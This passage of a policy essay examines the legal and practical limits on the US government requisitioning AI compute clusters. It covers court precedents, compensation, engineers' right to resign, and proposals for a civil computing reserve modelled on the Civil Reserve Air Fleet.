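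A president who ignored these conditions would face a challenge under *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Defense Production Act still included a requisition power, but the government thought its procedures were too slow. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Truman had no authority to seize the mills without Congress. Justice Robert Jackson added that a president's power is weakest when it conflicts with the will of Congress. Someone challenging the seizure of a cluster could argue that Congress showed its opposition to such seizures by letting the general requisition power lapse in 1953.

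The steel companies won their 1952 case against Truman's seizure of their mills, but by then the government had held the mills for nearly eight weeks. A competent crew could wipe a seized AI cluster and start serving an open-weight model in two to four weeks, so in an emergency officials might get most of what they wanted before the Supreme Court stopped an unlawful seizure. A lower court could act sooner, as one did in 1952, although an appeals court suspended its order the next day. Truman left the steel companies' presidents in charge of the mills, but an obstructive AI laboratory could refuse such an arrangement.

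#### Paying for what the government takes

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation for property it takes. For a temporary seizure, courts usually start from the market rent. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, so a government that took the same capacity at that price would owe about $41 million a day.

A cloud company that lost its customers during a seizure might be able to claim compensation for the lost business, as a laundry did after the Second World War. In 1942 the Army took over the Kimball laundry in Omaha for the rest of the war, and the company lost its customers because it had nowhere else to wash their clothes. The Supreme Court held in 1949 that the government had to compensate the company for the lost business as well as for the use of the building.

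Tenants might receive no compensation. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a buyer had contracted for steel at a favorable price before the government requisitioned the steelmaker's entire output. The Supreme Court ruled that the government had taken the steel and not the buyer's contract, so it owed the buyer nothing. An AI company that leased specific machines would probably have a better claim than one that had only bought a cloud service. A tenant that expected to lose its computing capacity without compensation would have little reason to leave its code and weights behind.

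### Engineers can resign

The Defense Production Act applies to contracts and orders "other than contracts of employment", so a president can use it to order Amazon to run a cluster for the government but not to make an Amazon engineer work. If the engineer resigns, Amazon still has to perform the order and find a replacement.

The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery and forbids involuntary servitude except as punishment for a crime. In *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that in effect made it a crime to leave a job while owing money to the employer. American courts also generally refuse to order someone to perform a personal service, even one the person agreed to in a contract. A court may instead order the person to pay damages or bar them from working for a competitor.

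Courts can compel people to disclose information more readily than they can compel them to work. A court can order a former employee to testify about where a company keeps its encryption keys, and jail the employee for refusing. It can also order a company to hand over a password. An engineer's resignation may therefore be a nuisance to officials who only need credentials, but it could be a serious loss to a government that needs months of skilled work.

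Engineers also have practical reasons to stay. Those who leave may lose unvested shares. An engineer on an H-1B work visa generally has up to 60 days after leaving to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. These pressures would keep some people in their jobs but would work best on junior staff, because the most sought-after researchers can usually find another employer within days.

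#### Drafting people with special skills

A military draft is the main exception to the right to quit. In 1918 the Supreme Court held that compulsory military service is not involuntary servitude. A drafted engineer who disobeyed an order to repair a cluster could face a court-martial.

The existing draft system would be badly suited to finding the engineers needed to run requisitioned compute. The United States has drafted nobody since 1973, and Congress would have to authorize a new draft. Registration covers only men aged 18 to 25, but many experienced engineers are older or are women. People in the country on temporary work visas are exempt. To draft the engineers it needed, the government would need a new law from Congress that targets a particular skill.

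Congress has passed a law to draft people by profession before. During the Korean War, it allowed the military to draft doctors and dentists up to the age of 50, well past the age at which most men stopped being liable. Many doctors volunteered once they knew they might be drafted, because volunteers had more say over when and where they served. In 1987 Congress told the Selective Service System, the agency that would run a draft, to prepare a standby plan for drafting medical workers. The plan covers men and women in more than 60 fields.

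In 2004 the agency also acknowledged that it was planning for a possible draft of people with computing and foreign-language skills, and its spokesman said the procedures might take about two years to work out. Congress later asked a national commission to consider, among other things, whether to change the draft to obtain people with cyber and engineering skills. The commission's 2020 report proposed a reserve of people with critical skills and a national roster of volunteers.

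The doctor draft suggests that a government can compel specialists to serve, but AI engineers differ from doctors in two ways. A doctor who resents the Army still has a professional duty to the patient, while an engineer may feel no such duty to a training run, especially one the government took from the engineer's employer. Qualified engineers are also much harder to identify than qualified surgeons, because no license certifies that a person can keep 100,000 chips working on one job.

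### Apple and Lavabit

Two disputes over encryption show how technical staff may respond when a court orders them to do something they oppose. In February 2016 a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to help the FBI get into the work iPhone of one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. The attacker's employer, the county, owned the phone and agreed to the search. The phone would erase its data after too many wrong passcodes, so the FBI wanted Apple to write a version of its operating system without that protection.

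Apple estimated that the job would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. The following month, the New York Times reported that some of the company's engineers might refuse the work or quit if a court insisted. Others could have replaced them, but few people knew the relevant parts of the system well, and each resignation would have slowed the job.

Apple's engineers never had to decide whether to quit, because the FBI withdrew its request in late March after an outside party found a way into the phone. In a separate case in New York, another magistrate judge had refused to make Apple help unlock a phone. Rozenshtein notes that in both cases the government relied on the All Writs Act, which lets courts issue orders to support their other powers, whereas the Defense Production Act explicitly authorizes compulsion. The government would therefore have a stronger legal case against an AI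 company than it had against Apple, but the company's engineers could still quit.

In July 2013 a court ordered Ladar Levison, the owner of a small encrypted email service called Lavabit, to give the FBI the service's encryption keys. On August 2 he complied in a way that was almost useless to the FBI, handing over an 11-page printout of the keys in 4-point type. Prosecutors complained that agents would have to type in 2,560 barely legible characters without a mistake.

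The judge fined Levison $5,000 a day until he provided the keys in electronic form, and he gave in after two days. He then shut Lavabit down, so the FBI had keys to a service that no longer carried messages.

The Lavabit case gives a government some reason to expect that it could obtain a cluster's encryption keys. A key is short, and a technician can quickly test whether it works, so a court can keep raising the penalty until it receives the right one. Keys may therefore be among the easier things to compel, provided that a person or company within the court's reach still has them. A fine cannot recover a checkpoint that the company deleted before the order arrived.

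### Work that officials cannot judge

Compelling an engineer to do weeks of good work is much harder than compelling someone to hand over a key, because the person giving the order may be unable to tell whether the work is good. Engineers could slow a cluster down without breaking any rules, and could sincerely say they were being careful with government property. Suppose a training run on 100,000 chips fails every 30 minutes and the staff normally restart it in 10. If they begin asking an official to approve each restart, and approval takes 20 minutes, each restart takes 30 minutes instead. If saving a checkpoint takes one minute, the share of time spent on productive training falls from 55% to 28%, after accounting for repeated work and failures during restarts.

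Engineers could also slow the work by using laboratories' existing security procedures. An engineer can insist on a second person's approval for access to the weights, ask for a full review of every software change, or follow an outdated manual exactly. Letting supervisors bypass these steps would save time but weaken the cluster's protection against sabotage, which officials would have particular reason to fear from an unwilling crew.

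Officials could detect some deliberately poor service by comparing the cluster's performance with its old logs. If the same machines had been productive for 90% of the previous month and the rate fell to 60% after the order, the operator would have to explain the change. The government could also pay by results, or ask engineers from a competing laboratory to inspect the work. Computing time and uptime are fairly easy to measure, so a firm would struggle to withhold them unnoticed for long.

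A newly trained model is much harder to judge. Officials can run standard tests on it, but they don't know what score the team would have reached with its best data and full attention. A team can also tune a model to do well on the officials' chosen tests while neglecting everything else. If the score is disappointing, the firm can truthfully say that many training runs done in good faith also have disappointing results.

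A firm can also lose essential staff while complying fully with an order. jhallard expected three or four senior people to leave within a month of a forced retraining. If they included the person who understood why the training data was mixed as it was, the remaining staff might follow every instruction and still produce a worse model. The law provides no remedy for this, because nobody has disobeyed the order.

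### Why most firms would probably cooperate anyway

Firms rarely resist openly. The Pentagon's ordinary suppliers routinely fill rated orders, mostly for things they already sell. Firms want future contracts, and their executives want to avoid prison. Rozenshtein, drawing on Bullock, expected that even Anthropic would obey a formal order under protest while asking a court to suspend it. The government would then have the company's help for at least the days or weeks before a judge decided.

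Most employees also stay when they disagree with their employer. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, but only about a dozen reportedly resigned. Google still decided not to renew the contract, because its managers cared about their staff's opinion and were free to give up the work. Managers under a compulsory order could not have done the same.

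Patriotism might do even more than penalties to secure engineers' cooperation. After an attack on the United States, many engineers would volunteer. A government that took a cluster to win an argument with its owner would get much less goodwill, and the same engineers might look for new jobs. The proportion who threatened to leave in past disputes is therefore a poor guide to what would happen in a war.

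Compulsion would most likely secure ordinary competence from engineers. That is enough for the Act's easiest uses, such as moving a government job to the front of the queue or keeping an inference service online. It may well be enough to keep a familiar training run going, because the engineers would only have to repeat recent work. It is probably not enough to produce a leading new model, which depends on scarce researchers doing their best work for a year or more.

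### Requisition under Chinese law

Chinese law gives the state explicit powers that the US government lacks. Under the National Defense Mobilization Law, which took effect in 2010, authorities can requisition civilian equipment, facilities and premises once the state has ordered a mobilization. Organizations and individuals must accept the requisition. The authorities must return what they can after use and compensate owners for losses.

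During a mobilization, the Chinese law can also make men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55 liable for defense service, which includes supporting military operations, with exemptions for certain kinds of work. A Chinese official could therefore have a legal basis for calling up a cluster's engineers as well as taking the cluster. An American official would need a new act of Congress to do the same.

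These powers would make it easier to keep a crew on site and obtain passwords from a domestic firm. Chinese officials would still find it difficult to tell whether a repair was slow because the fault was hard or because the engineer was working slowly. If the cluster used Nvidia hardware, they might also need help from the American company's staff, over whom they would have no authority.

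## What this means for emergency plans to redirect compute

The Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* (July 2025) recommends that the Defense Department make agreements with cloud companies and other operators to "codify priority access to computing resources in the event of a national emergency". Such agreements would let the government get computing power without seizing it. The plan only recommends them, and each operator would still have to sign one, although Defense One (2025) reported that the plan grants the Pentagon this access.

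Like a compulsory order, such an agreement would leave the operator's staff and systems in place. It could also settle questions that might otherwise take up the first week of an emergency, such as how many chips the operator must free, how quickly and at what price.

### What the Pentagon has arranged since 2025

By early December 2026 no signed agreement of this kind appeared to be public. The Pentagon has mostly bought ordinary services. In July 2025 it hired Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI workflows for national security (Albon's *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (2025)). It also plans to open its $9 billion cloud contract to companies beyond the four largest providers (Wakeman's *Pentagon to solicit entrants for next giant cloud-service contract vehicle* (2026)). Amazon has launched a cloud service for private companies' classified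 work and offered US intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in credits (Konkel's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads* (2026)). Deals like these give the government accounts and working relationships that would save time in an emergency, but buying a cloud service doesn't settle whose computing jobs stop when chips run short.

Congress has paid more attention to where the military's data centers go. The 2026 defense act includes rules for data centers on military bases (Congressional Research Service, *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026), and a House spending bill would require more scrutiny of them (Picon, *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan*, 2026). The House Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 act includes a framework for rapidly deploying new AI models, which could help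 the Pentagon adopt them sooner but wouldn't reserve any chips. By October, the full House and a Senate committee had each passed a version of the 2027 act (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026).

The Pentagon has made more progress getting several companies' models onto its classified networks, mainly because it had to replace Anthropic's. On September 10, 2026, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other vendors (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Users of Maven, a military targeting and intelligence system, had switched months earlier and were now using OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Michael said it had been a mistake to rely on any single company's model.

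That move shows how long changing models can take even under good conditions. The new vendors wanted the business and the government kept control of its own networks, but the work was still unfinished a week after the 180-day deadline the Pentagon set in March. Loading a new model takes hours, so most of the delay presumably came from security approvals and adapting the programs that use the model.

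Requisitioning more chips also wouldn't remove limits on how officials can use AI models. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours of work on government systems. The Pentagon's unclassified AI service, GenAI.mil, didn't let this official build AI agents or connect the models to email.

#### How much computing a war might need

Some advocates of a computing reserve argue that the Pentagon would run out of capacity in a major war. *Data centers could help determine who wins the next war* (Ma, 2026) quotes a retired general who called a wartime shortage "catastrophic". SCSP, a Washington think tank, reports that daily use of AI on Maven rose by 4,425% during the first 38 days of the US campaign Operation Epic Fury and peaked at 20 billion tokens a day.

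That is a large increase but still a small amount of computing. If an H200 running Kimi K3.1 Pro produces 475 tokens a second, or about 41 million a day, then 20 billion a day would take about 490 chips. The Pentagon might need a few thousand to handle busy hours. Another increase of the same proportion would require about 22,000 chips, less than a quarter of a 100,000-chip cluster. SCSP expects a war with China to demand far more computing than current plans provide. It may be right, because AI agents can use tokens much faster than people do, but the figures from Epic Fury don't yet justify taking over a large commercial site.

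### What different plans need from the owner

Plans to redirect computing power have very different purposes, and a plan that suits one may be useless for another.

| Purpose | What the government needs from the owner | Most useful preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a dangerous use | A record of which jobs run where | A current list of sites and people to call |
| Buy computing time | Working machines and the staff who run them | A contract with a price and a notice period |
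| Run an existing model for the government | The same, plus the developer's weights and inference code for a closed model | A tested copy on an approved network |
| Move capacity to a favored laboratory | Working machines, and help in moving the present tenants off them | A laboratory that already uses those chips |
| Build a new frontier model | Nearly everything, including willing researchers | Long-term contracts with an existing laboratory |

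Cutting the power is the simplest way to stop a dangerous use, but it also cuts off the data center's other customers, which might include a hospital. To stop only the dangerous job, officials need an operator who can find it. They also need to know where else the same model runs, because closing one site would barely interrupt a model like Claude.

If the operator stays, moving capacity to a favored laboratory can be almost as quick as buying compute time, but it forces some tenants to leave. Those tenants may sue, delete their files or warn other companies not to rent from that operator.

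### Proposals for a national AI project

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made the best-known proposal for a state-directed model. In November 2024 it recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to develop AI that equals or surpasses people at all mental work. The government would sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. The Pentagon would give AI supplies a DX rating, the higher of the two priority ratings under the Defense Production Act.

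Under contracts like these, the companies' staff, code and weights would presumably stay where they were. But the recommendation is only a few lines long, and it leaves open which company would lead, whether rivals would have to share their code and what would happen if their researchers refused to work together.

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that such a project might assemble the equivalent of 27 million H100s if it spent about the same share of the economy as the Apollo moon program did at its peak. By the end of 2027, these could complete a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, roughly 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 needed. The estimate covers chips, money and electricity, but not how well anyone could use them.

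The larger the machine, the more the project would need experienced staff. If each new chip did the work of ten H100s, the project would have 2.7 million chips. At the failure rate Meta had with Llama 3, one would fail about every 67 seconds, far too often to restart every chip after each failure. The project would have to divide its chips into many groups that could fail separately, as Meta has begun to do, and few people outside the largest companies have tried this.

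*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, has two endings. In one, the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the most ambitious projects of five trailing companies and sell most of their computing power to the leader, OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI computing rises from 20% to 50%. The Act doesn't clearly allow such a sale, but the plan is technically more plausible than handing the machines to a new government agency, because OpenBrain has its own engineers, code and weights.

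Even so, OpenBrain could not use all the redirected compute at once. It would take over many sites from companies that had just lost their main projects, and some of those sites might use chips it had never programmed. The Colossus 1 handover took up to two months even with a willing owner. SpaceX also had trouble making its own campuses work together on one job, so OpenBrain might use the new sites for inference and separate experiments long before it could include them in one training run. That would still be valuable in the scenario, because AI agents do much of OpenBrain's research.

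#### Gradual control

Some AI governance researchers expect the US government to take control of the AI industry gradually rather than all at once. In this process, which they call soft nationalization, officials add new forms of control as their security concerns grow. Officials might begin with inspections and contracts, then require security clearances for leading researchers, and later take board seats or allocate computing power, with full ownership as a last resort.

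This approach deals more directly with people and weights than the other proposals. It includes measures to restrict where researchers can work, hire them into government and claim ownership of what they develop, but these measures could make the researchers reluctant to work.

The Pentagon already owns stakes in some private companies. A Senate defense panel wants to create an oversight board for these investments and require briefings on them, according to Williams's *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies* (2026). Shares in an AI company might give officials votes and information, but not accounts on its servers or the skills to restart a training run. The main practical advantage of taking control gradually is that officials who have worked with a laboratory for a year are more likely to know whom to call and which systems matter.

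### The Civil Reserve Air Fleet

Several proposals for a computing reserve copy the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, which the US government created in the early 1950s. Airlines pledge aircraft that the military can use in an emergency. Until then, the aircraft fly their usual commercial routes. In return for the pledge, airlines can bid for the Pentagon's peacetime passenger and cargo business, and an airline that pledges more can receive a larger share.

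The head of the military's transport command can activate the fleet with the defense secretary's approval, in stages for a regional crisis, a major war or full national mobilization. Airlines generally have 24 hours to provide an aircraft, or 48 in a full mobilization. They provide several crews for each aircraft and continue to maintain it. The government pays for the flights and can insure the aircraft when commercial insurers will not.

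The Pentagon has activated the Civil Reserve Air Fleet three times. In the Gulf War of 1990–91, commercial aircraft carried about two-thirds of the troops who went by air and about a quarter of the air cargo. The second activation was for the invasion of Iraq in 2003. In August 2021, six airlines supplied 18 aircraft for the evacuation of Afghanistan. Military aircraft flew into Kabul, and the airliners picked people up at bases in other countries, so the airlines' crews did much the same work as usual.

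The government avoided nearly all the difficulties of a seizure because it never had to find pilots, learn an airline's procedures or obtain spare parts. It also knew in advance which aircraft it could expect.

### A computing reserve

Redirecting compute in an emergency had something like a first trial in March 2020, when government agencies, universities and companies pooled their supercomputers for COVID-19 research. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021) reports that the group had a working process within a week. The group eventually had 43 members and supported more than 100 projects. Together, its machines could perform about 6 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, less than a fifth of what 100,000 H100s could perform in double precision.

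The council, a White House body, concluded that researchers needed experts, software and data as well as machines. The improvised effort had overworked its staff and delayed other science. It could support only research that the participants were willing to publish, which ruled out most military and much commercial work. The council therefore proposed a permanent reserve, which it compared to the Civil Reserve Air Fleet and to the merchant ships and sailors that the military can call on in wartime.

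The National Strategic Computing Reserve now has a pilot office, whose members include the Defense and Energy departments, according to NITRD, the federal program that coordinates computing research. In August 2024, 20 experts met to discuss how the reserve might respond to a huge gas leak in Chesapeake Bay and an eruption of Mount Rainier. According to *National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report* (Cohen and Patel, 2024), they thought agencies could solve the technical problems fairly quickly, but that getting authority to share their machines could take months, even in a crisis. The exercise was a discussion, so nobody moved a job from one machine to another. No companies took part, although they own most of the chips an AI reserve would need.

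#### What an operator might pledge

The table outlines how a reserve for AI clusters could work. The example operator has about 325,000 GPUs, the number Anthropic was renting from SpaceX in July 2026. The rent of about $3,850 per GPU per month is Anthropic's monthly payment of $1.25 billion divided by that number. The other figures are illustrative.

| | Regional crisis | Major war | National mobilization |
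|---|---|---|---|
| Chips pledged | 2,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Time to deliver them | 24 hours | 3 days | 2 weeks |
| Likely use | Serving a few models | Serving models across the military | Very large numbers of AI agents, or training |
| Rent per month | $8 million | $77 million | $385 million |

The pledge has to specify the type of chip and how the chips connect. Twenty thousand GPUs spread across ten buildings would suit inference but could be nearly useless for a synchronous training run. The pledge also has to include storage and enough network capacity to bring in the government's data.

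An operator could free a few thousand chips within a day by pausing its own research jobs once they had saved a checkpoint. Cloud companies already sell some capacity at a discount in exchange for the right to take it back, and Amazon normally gives these customers two minutes' warning. A reserve could use this capacity before interrupting anyone else. To free 100,000 chips, the operator would probably have to move paying tenants, so their contracts should list the services that must not be interrupted, such as hospital systems.

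The operator's own staff would still run the machines, but those who might see classified work would need security clearances. To fill five posts around the clock, an operator might want 40 cleared people, about twice the minimum, to allow for illness and resignations. Clearances can take months, and people who aren't US citizens generally can't get them. The government could reduce the need for clearances by moving its unclassified work to the commercial chips, which would free its own secure machines for classified work.

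Payment could be harder to arrange than it is for airlines. The Pentagon's $9 billion cloud contract is worth about a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX over three years, so the promise of government business might not persuade the largest operators. Help with electricity and permits might be more attractive. IFP, a Washington think tank, has proposed giving such help to AI companies that meet strict security requirements. The government could ask for a computing pledge in the same bargain.

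An operator might also accept the benefits of joining the reserve and then hesitate when the emergency came. When the government asked for ideas in 2020, Hewlett Packard Enterprise suggested that reserve members should not be allowed to opt out if their machines matched a need. Penalties for late delivery would help, and would work best if officials had already checked that operators could deliver on time.

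#### Drills

The National Science and Technology Council recommended at least one exercise a year. A useful drill would start without warning and measure how long the operator took to free the chips and start serving an agreed model. Officials could then make the drill harder by cutting the connection to the operator's usual control plane, or by excluding the two engineers whom everyone normally calls.

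A two-day drill with 2,000 GPUs would cost about $500,000 at SpaceX's price. A drill with 100,000 would cost about $25 million, and the operator would also lose time while its customers' jobs stopped and restarted. A government might therefore run small drills every year and a full-size one much less often, though the small ones would miss faults that appear only at full scale.

The council estimated that an office to run its proposed reserve would cost $2 million a year, with another $2 million for software to connect the members' machines. Spare capacity would cost far more. The council suggested that agencies hold 20% more than they normally need. A government with 100,000 GPUs would need 20,000 extra, which would cost about $920 million a year at SpaceX's price. Researchers could use them between emergencies. Pledged commercial chips are cheaper because somebody else pays for them most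 of the time.

### Other preparations

A reserve depends on operators keeping their promises. Governments can also prepare for the possibility that an operator is unwilling, bankrupt or under attack.

#### Portable software

An agency can test its programs on clusters run by two different operators and on at least two families of chips. It can also keep its own copies of the open-weight models and public software it would need, along with instructions that a new engineer can follow. These preparations take some engineering time, and a portable program may run more slowly than one tuned for a single system.

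It is probably the best place to start, because it costs little and creates few new dangers. The agency needs nothing from an unwilling company, and the work remains useful even if the emergency never comes. The Pentagon's decision to use several companies' models offers similar protection if its programs can switch models without another six months of work.

#### Copies of weights and keys

A more contentious idea is escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable and releases it only under agreed conditions. A laboratory could deposit an encrypted copy of its weights and inference code, and divide the decryption key among several holders. Adi Shamir, an Israeli cryptographer, published a way to do this in 1979. The laboratory hides the key *K* in a curve whose other two numbers, *a* and *b*, it chooses at random:

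*f*(*x*) = *K* + *ax* + *bx*²

The scheme gives each of five holders a different point on the curve. Any three points are enough to work out the curve and *K*. Two points fit some curve for every possible *K*, so two holders together learn nothing about it. (Real systems use arithmetic in which numbers wrap around, so that two points give no hints about *K*.) The holders might be the laboratory, the Pentagon, a court, a congressional watchdog and an outside auditor. This would prevent the Pentagon from opening the copy alone and the laboratory from blocking its release alone.

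Storing a few terabytes costs almost nothing, but someone has to replace the copy of the model whenever the laboratory releases a new one and check that it runs. The risk of theft is a bigger problem. If each place that holds a readable copy has a 2% chance of losing it in a year, the chance that at least one of three such places does so is about 6%. Splitting the decryption key reduces this risk only while the copy stays encrypted. After an emergency release, officials would have a working model with no company monitoring how they used it, and they could fine-tune it to remove its refusals.

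The US government has proposed key escrow before. In 1993 the Clinton administration promoted the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while two federal agencies each held half of the key. The following year the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could evade the escrow system. The plan met strong public opposition, and the government eventually dropped it.

The benefit of holding AI weights in escrow may not justify the risk. Escrow would mainly spare a government from relying on American open-weight models, which are six months behind the best closed ones. That gap might be decisive in a cyberattack but would matter much less for most office work. The AI Action Plan recommends new standards for data centers that could withstand the most capable state attackers. A laboratory would have good reason to refuse to deposit its weights until the government had a building that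 met such standards.

#### Cleared standby teams

LawAI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* points out that federal hiring typically takes months, while days matter in a crisis, and recommends preparing ways to bring outside AI experts into government for short periods. The Trump administration's AI talent reserve is another attempt to do this, after an earlier reserve stalled (Washington Examiner's *Will Trump’s AI talent reserve succeed where the last one stalled?*).

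A team to run requisitioned clusters could be fairly small. If 60 engineers earning $500,000 a year trained for four weeks annually, their pay for those weeks would total about $2.3 million. They would also need security clearances before an emergency.

These teams are also a security risk. Engineers who have practiced taking over a cluster know how to lock out its owner, and a foreign intelligence service would be interested in that skill. Companies would probably cooperate more readily if the teams practiced on government machines and held no passwords to private ones.

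#### Government-owned clusters

The government would not need to requisition machines it already owned. The Pentagon has requested $4.2 billion for its own AI infrastructure, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure*. At an assumed $50,000 per chip, including its share of the building and network, that would buy 84,000 chips. Amazon and Nvidia also plan to build AI data centers with 100,000 GPUs for federal agencies (Edwards, 2026, *AWS, NVIDIA to Deploy 2M GPUs, Build Federal AI Factories*), though Amazon normally runs such installations itself.

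In a letter to congressional leaders, Lehane (2026), who runs OpenAI's global affairs, called for a permanent supply of "strategic compute," which he defined to include technical operators as well as chips, buildings and power. He cited Los Alamos National Laboratory, which could run OpenAI's o3 model soon after it became available because it already had a suitable supercomputer, Venado. OpenAI would gain customers from such a program, but the example is still a good one because Los Alamos had both the machine and the staff before it got the model.

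But government clusters age quickly, and chips kept idle until a war are a poor use of money. Large government orders could also raise prices for everyone else. It makes sense for a government to own enough compute for secret work that cannot run anywhere else, and to rely on pledged commercial capacity for sudden increases in demand.

Government ownership of compute also weakens one check on the misuse of power. A large surveillance program used to require many analysts, some of whom might refuse to take part or report it. If a government had its own cluster, a model without restrictions and a small crew with security clearances, far fewer people could object. A company's engineers sometimes provide this check now, as the Google staff who opposed Project Maven did, although they are unelected. Legislators could require permanent records of how officials use the machines and open those records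 to independent inspectors.

### Whether planning invites abuse

Critics can reasonably object that planning for compulsory use makes it more likely. A threat to seize a cluster is less frightening if officials would need a month to restart it, and drills that cut that time to a day would make seizure much more practical. Emergency powers can also outlast the emergency. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and his successors kept renewing it.

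Companies might also respond by moving some of their operations abroad. Few could move most of their machines quickly, but they could move their encryption keys and control planes much more easily. An American company that did this would still have to obey American courts, but officials who seized its cluster might find the cluster harder to use. A badly designed plan could therefore reduce the computing power available in an emergency.

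A government that needs computing power badly enough will try to take it even without a plan, and will do more damage that way. Its crew might wipe disks holding customers' work, or shut down services that people depend on, before anyone had settled compensation or a date for returning the machines. Officials threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act in February 2026 without any agreement on emergency computing in place, so a lack of planning offers companies little protection.

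This reply is a much more convincing defense of voluntary pledges than of secret preparations for a takeover. Under a pledge, a company knows what it may have to provide and what it will receive, so it has less reason to hide its keys. Secret plans give it no such assurance, and if they leaked, they would encourage companies to take the precautions that make a seized cluster hard to use.

The rules for activation could also limit abuse. The National Science and Technology Council wanted a separate federal body, rather than the office that runs the reserve, to approve activation. But both would answer to the same president. A law could end each activation after, say, 60 days unless Congress voted to extend it, and require the government to report publicly afterward what it had run.

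The record of the Civil Reserve Air Fleet is somewhat reassuring, because the Pentagon has activated it only three times in more than 70 years. But an AI cluster could be much more useful than airliners for monitoring a country's own citizens. A computing reserve would therefore need explicit limits on what the government may run, as well as on when it may take the machines.
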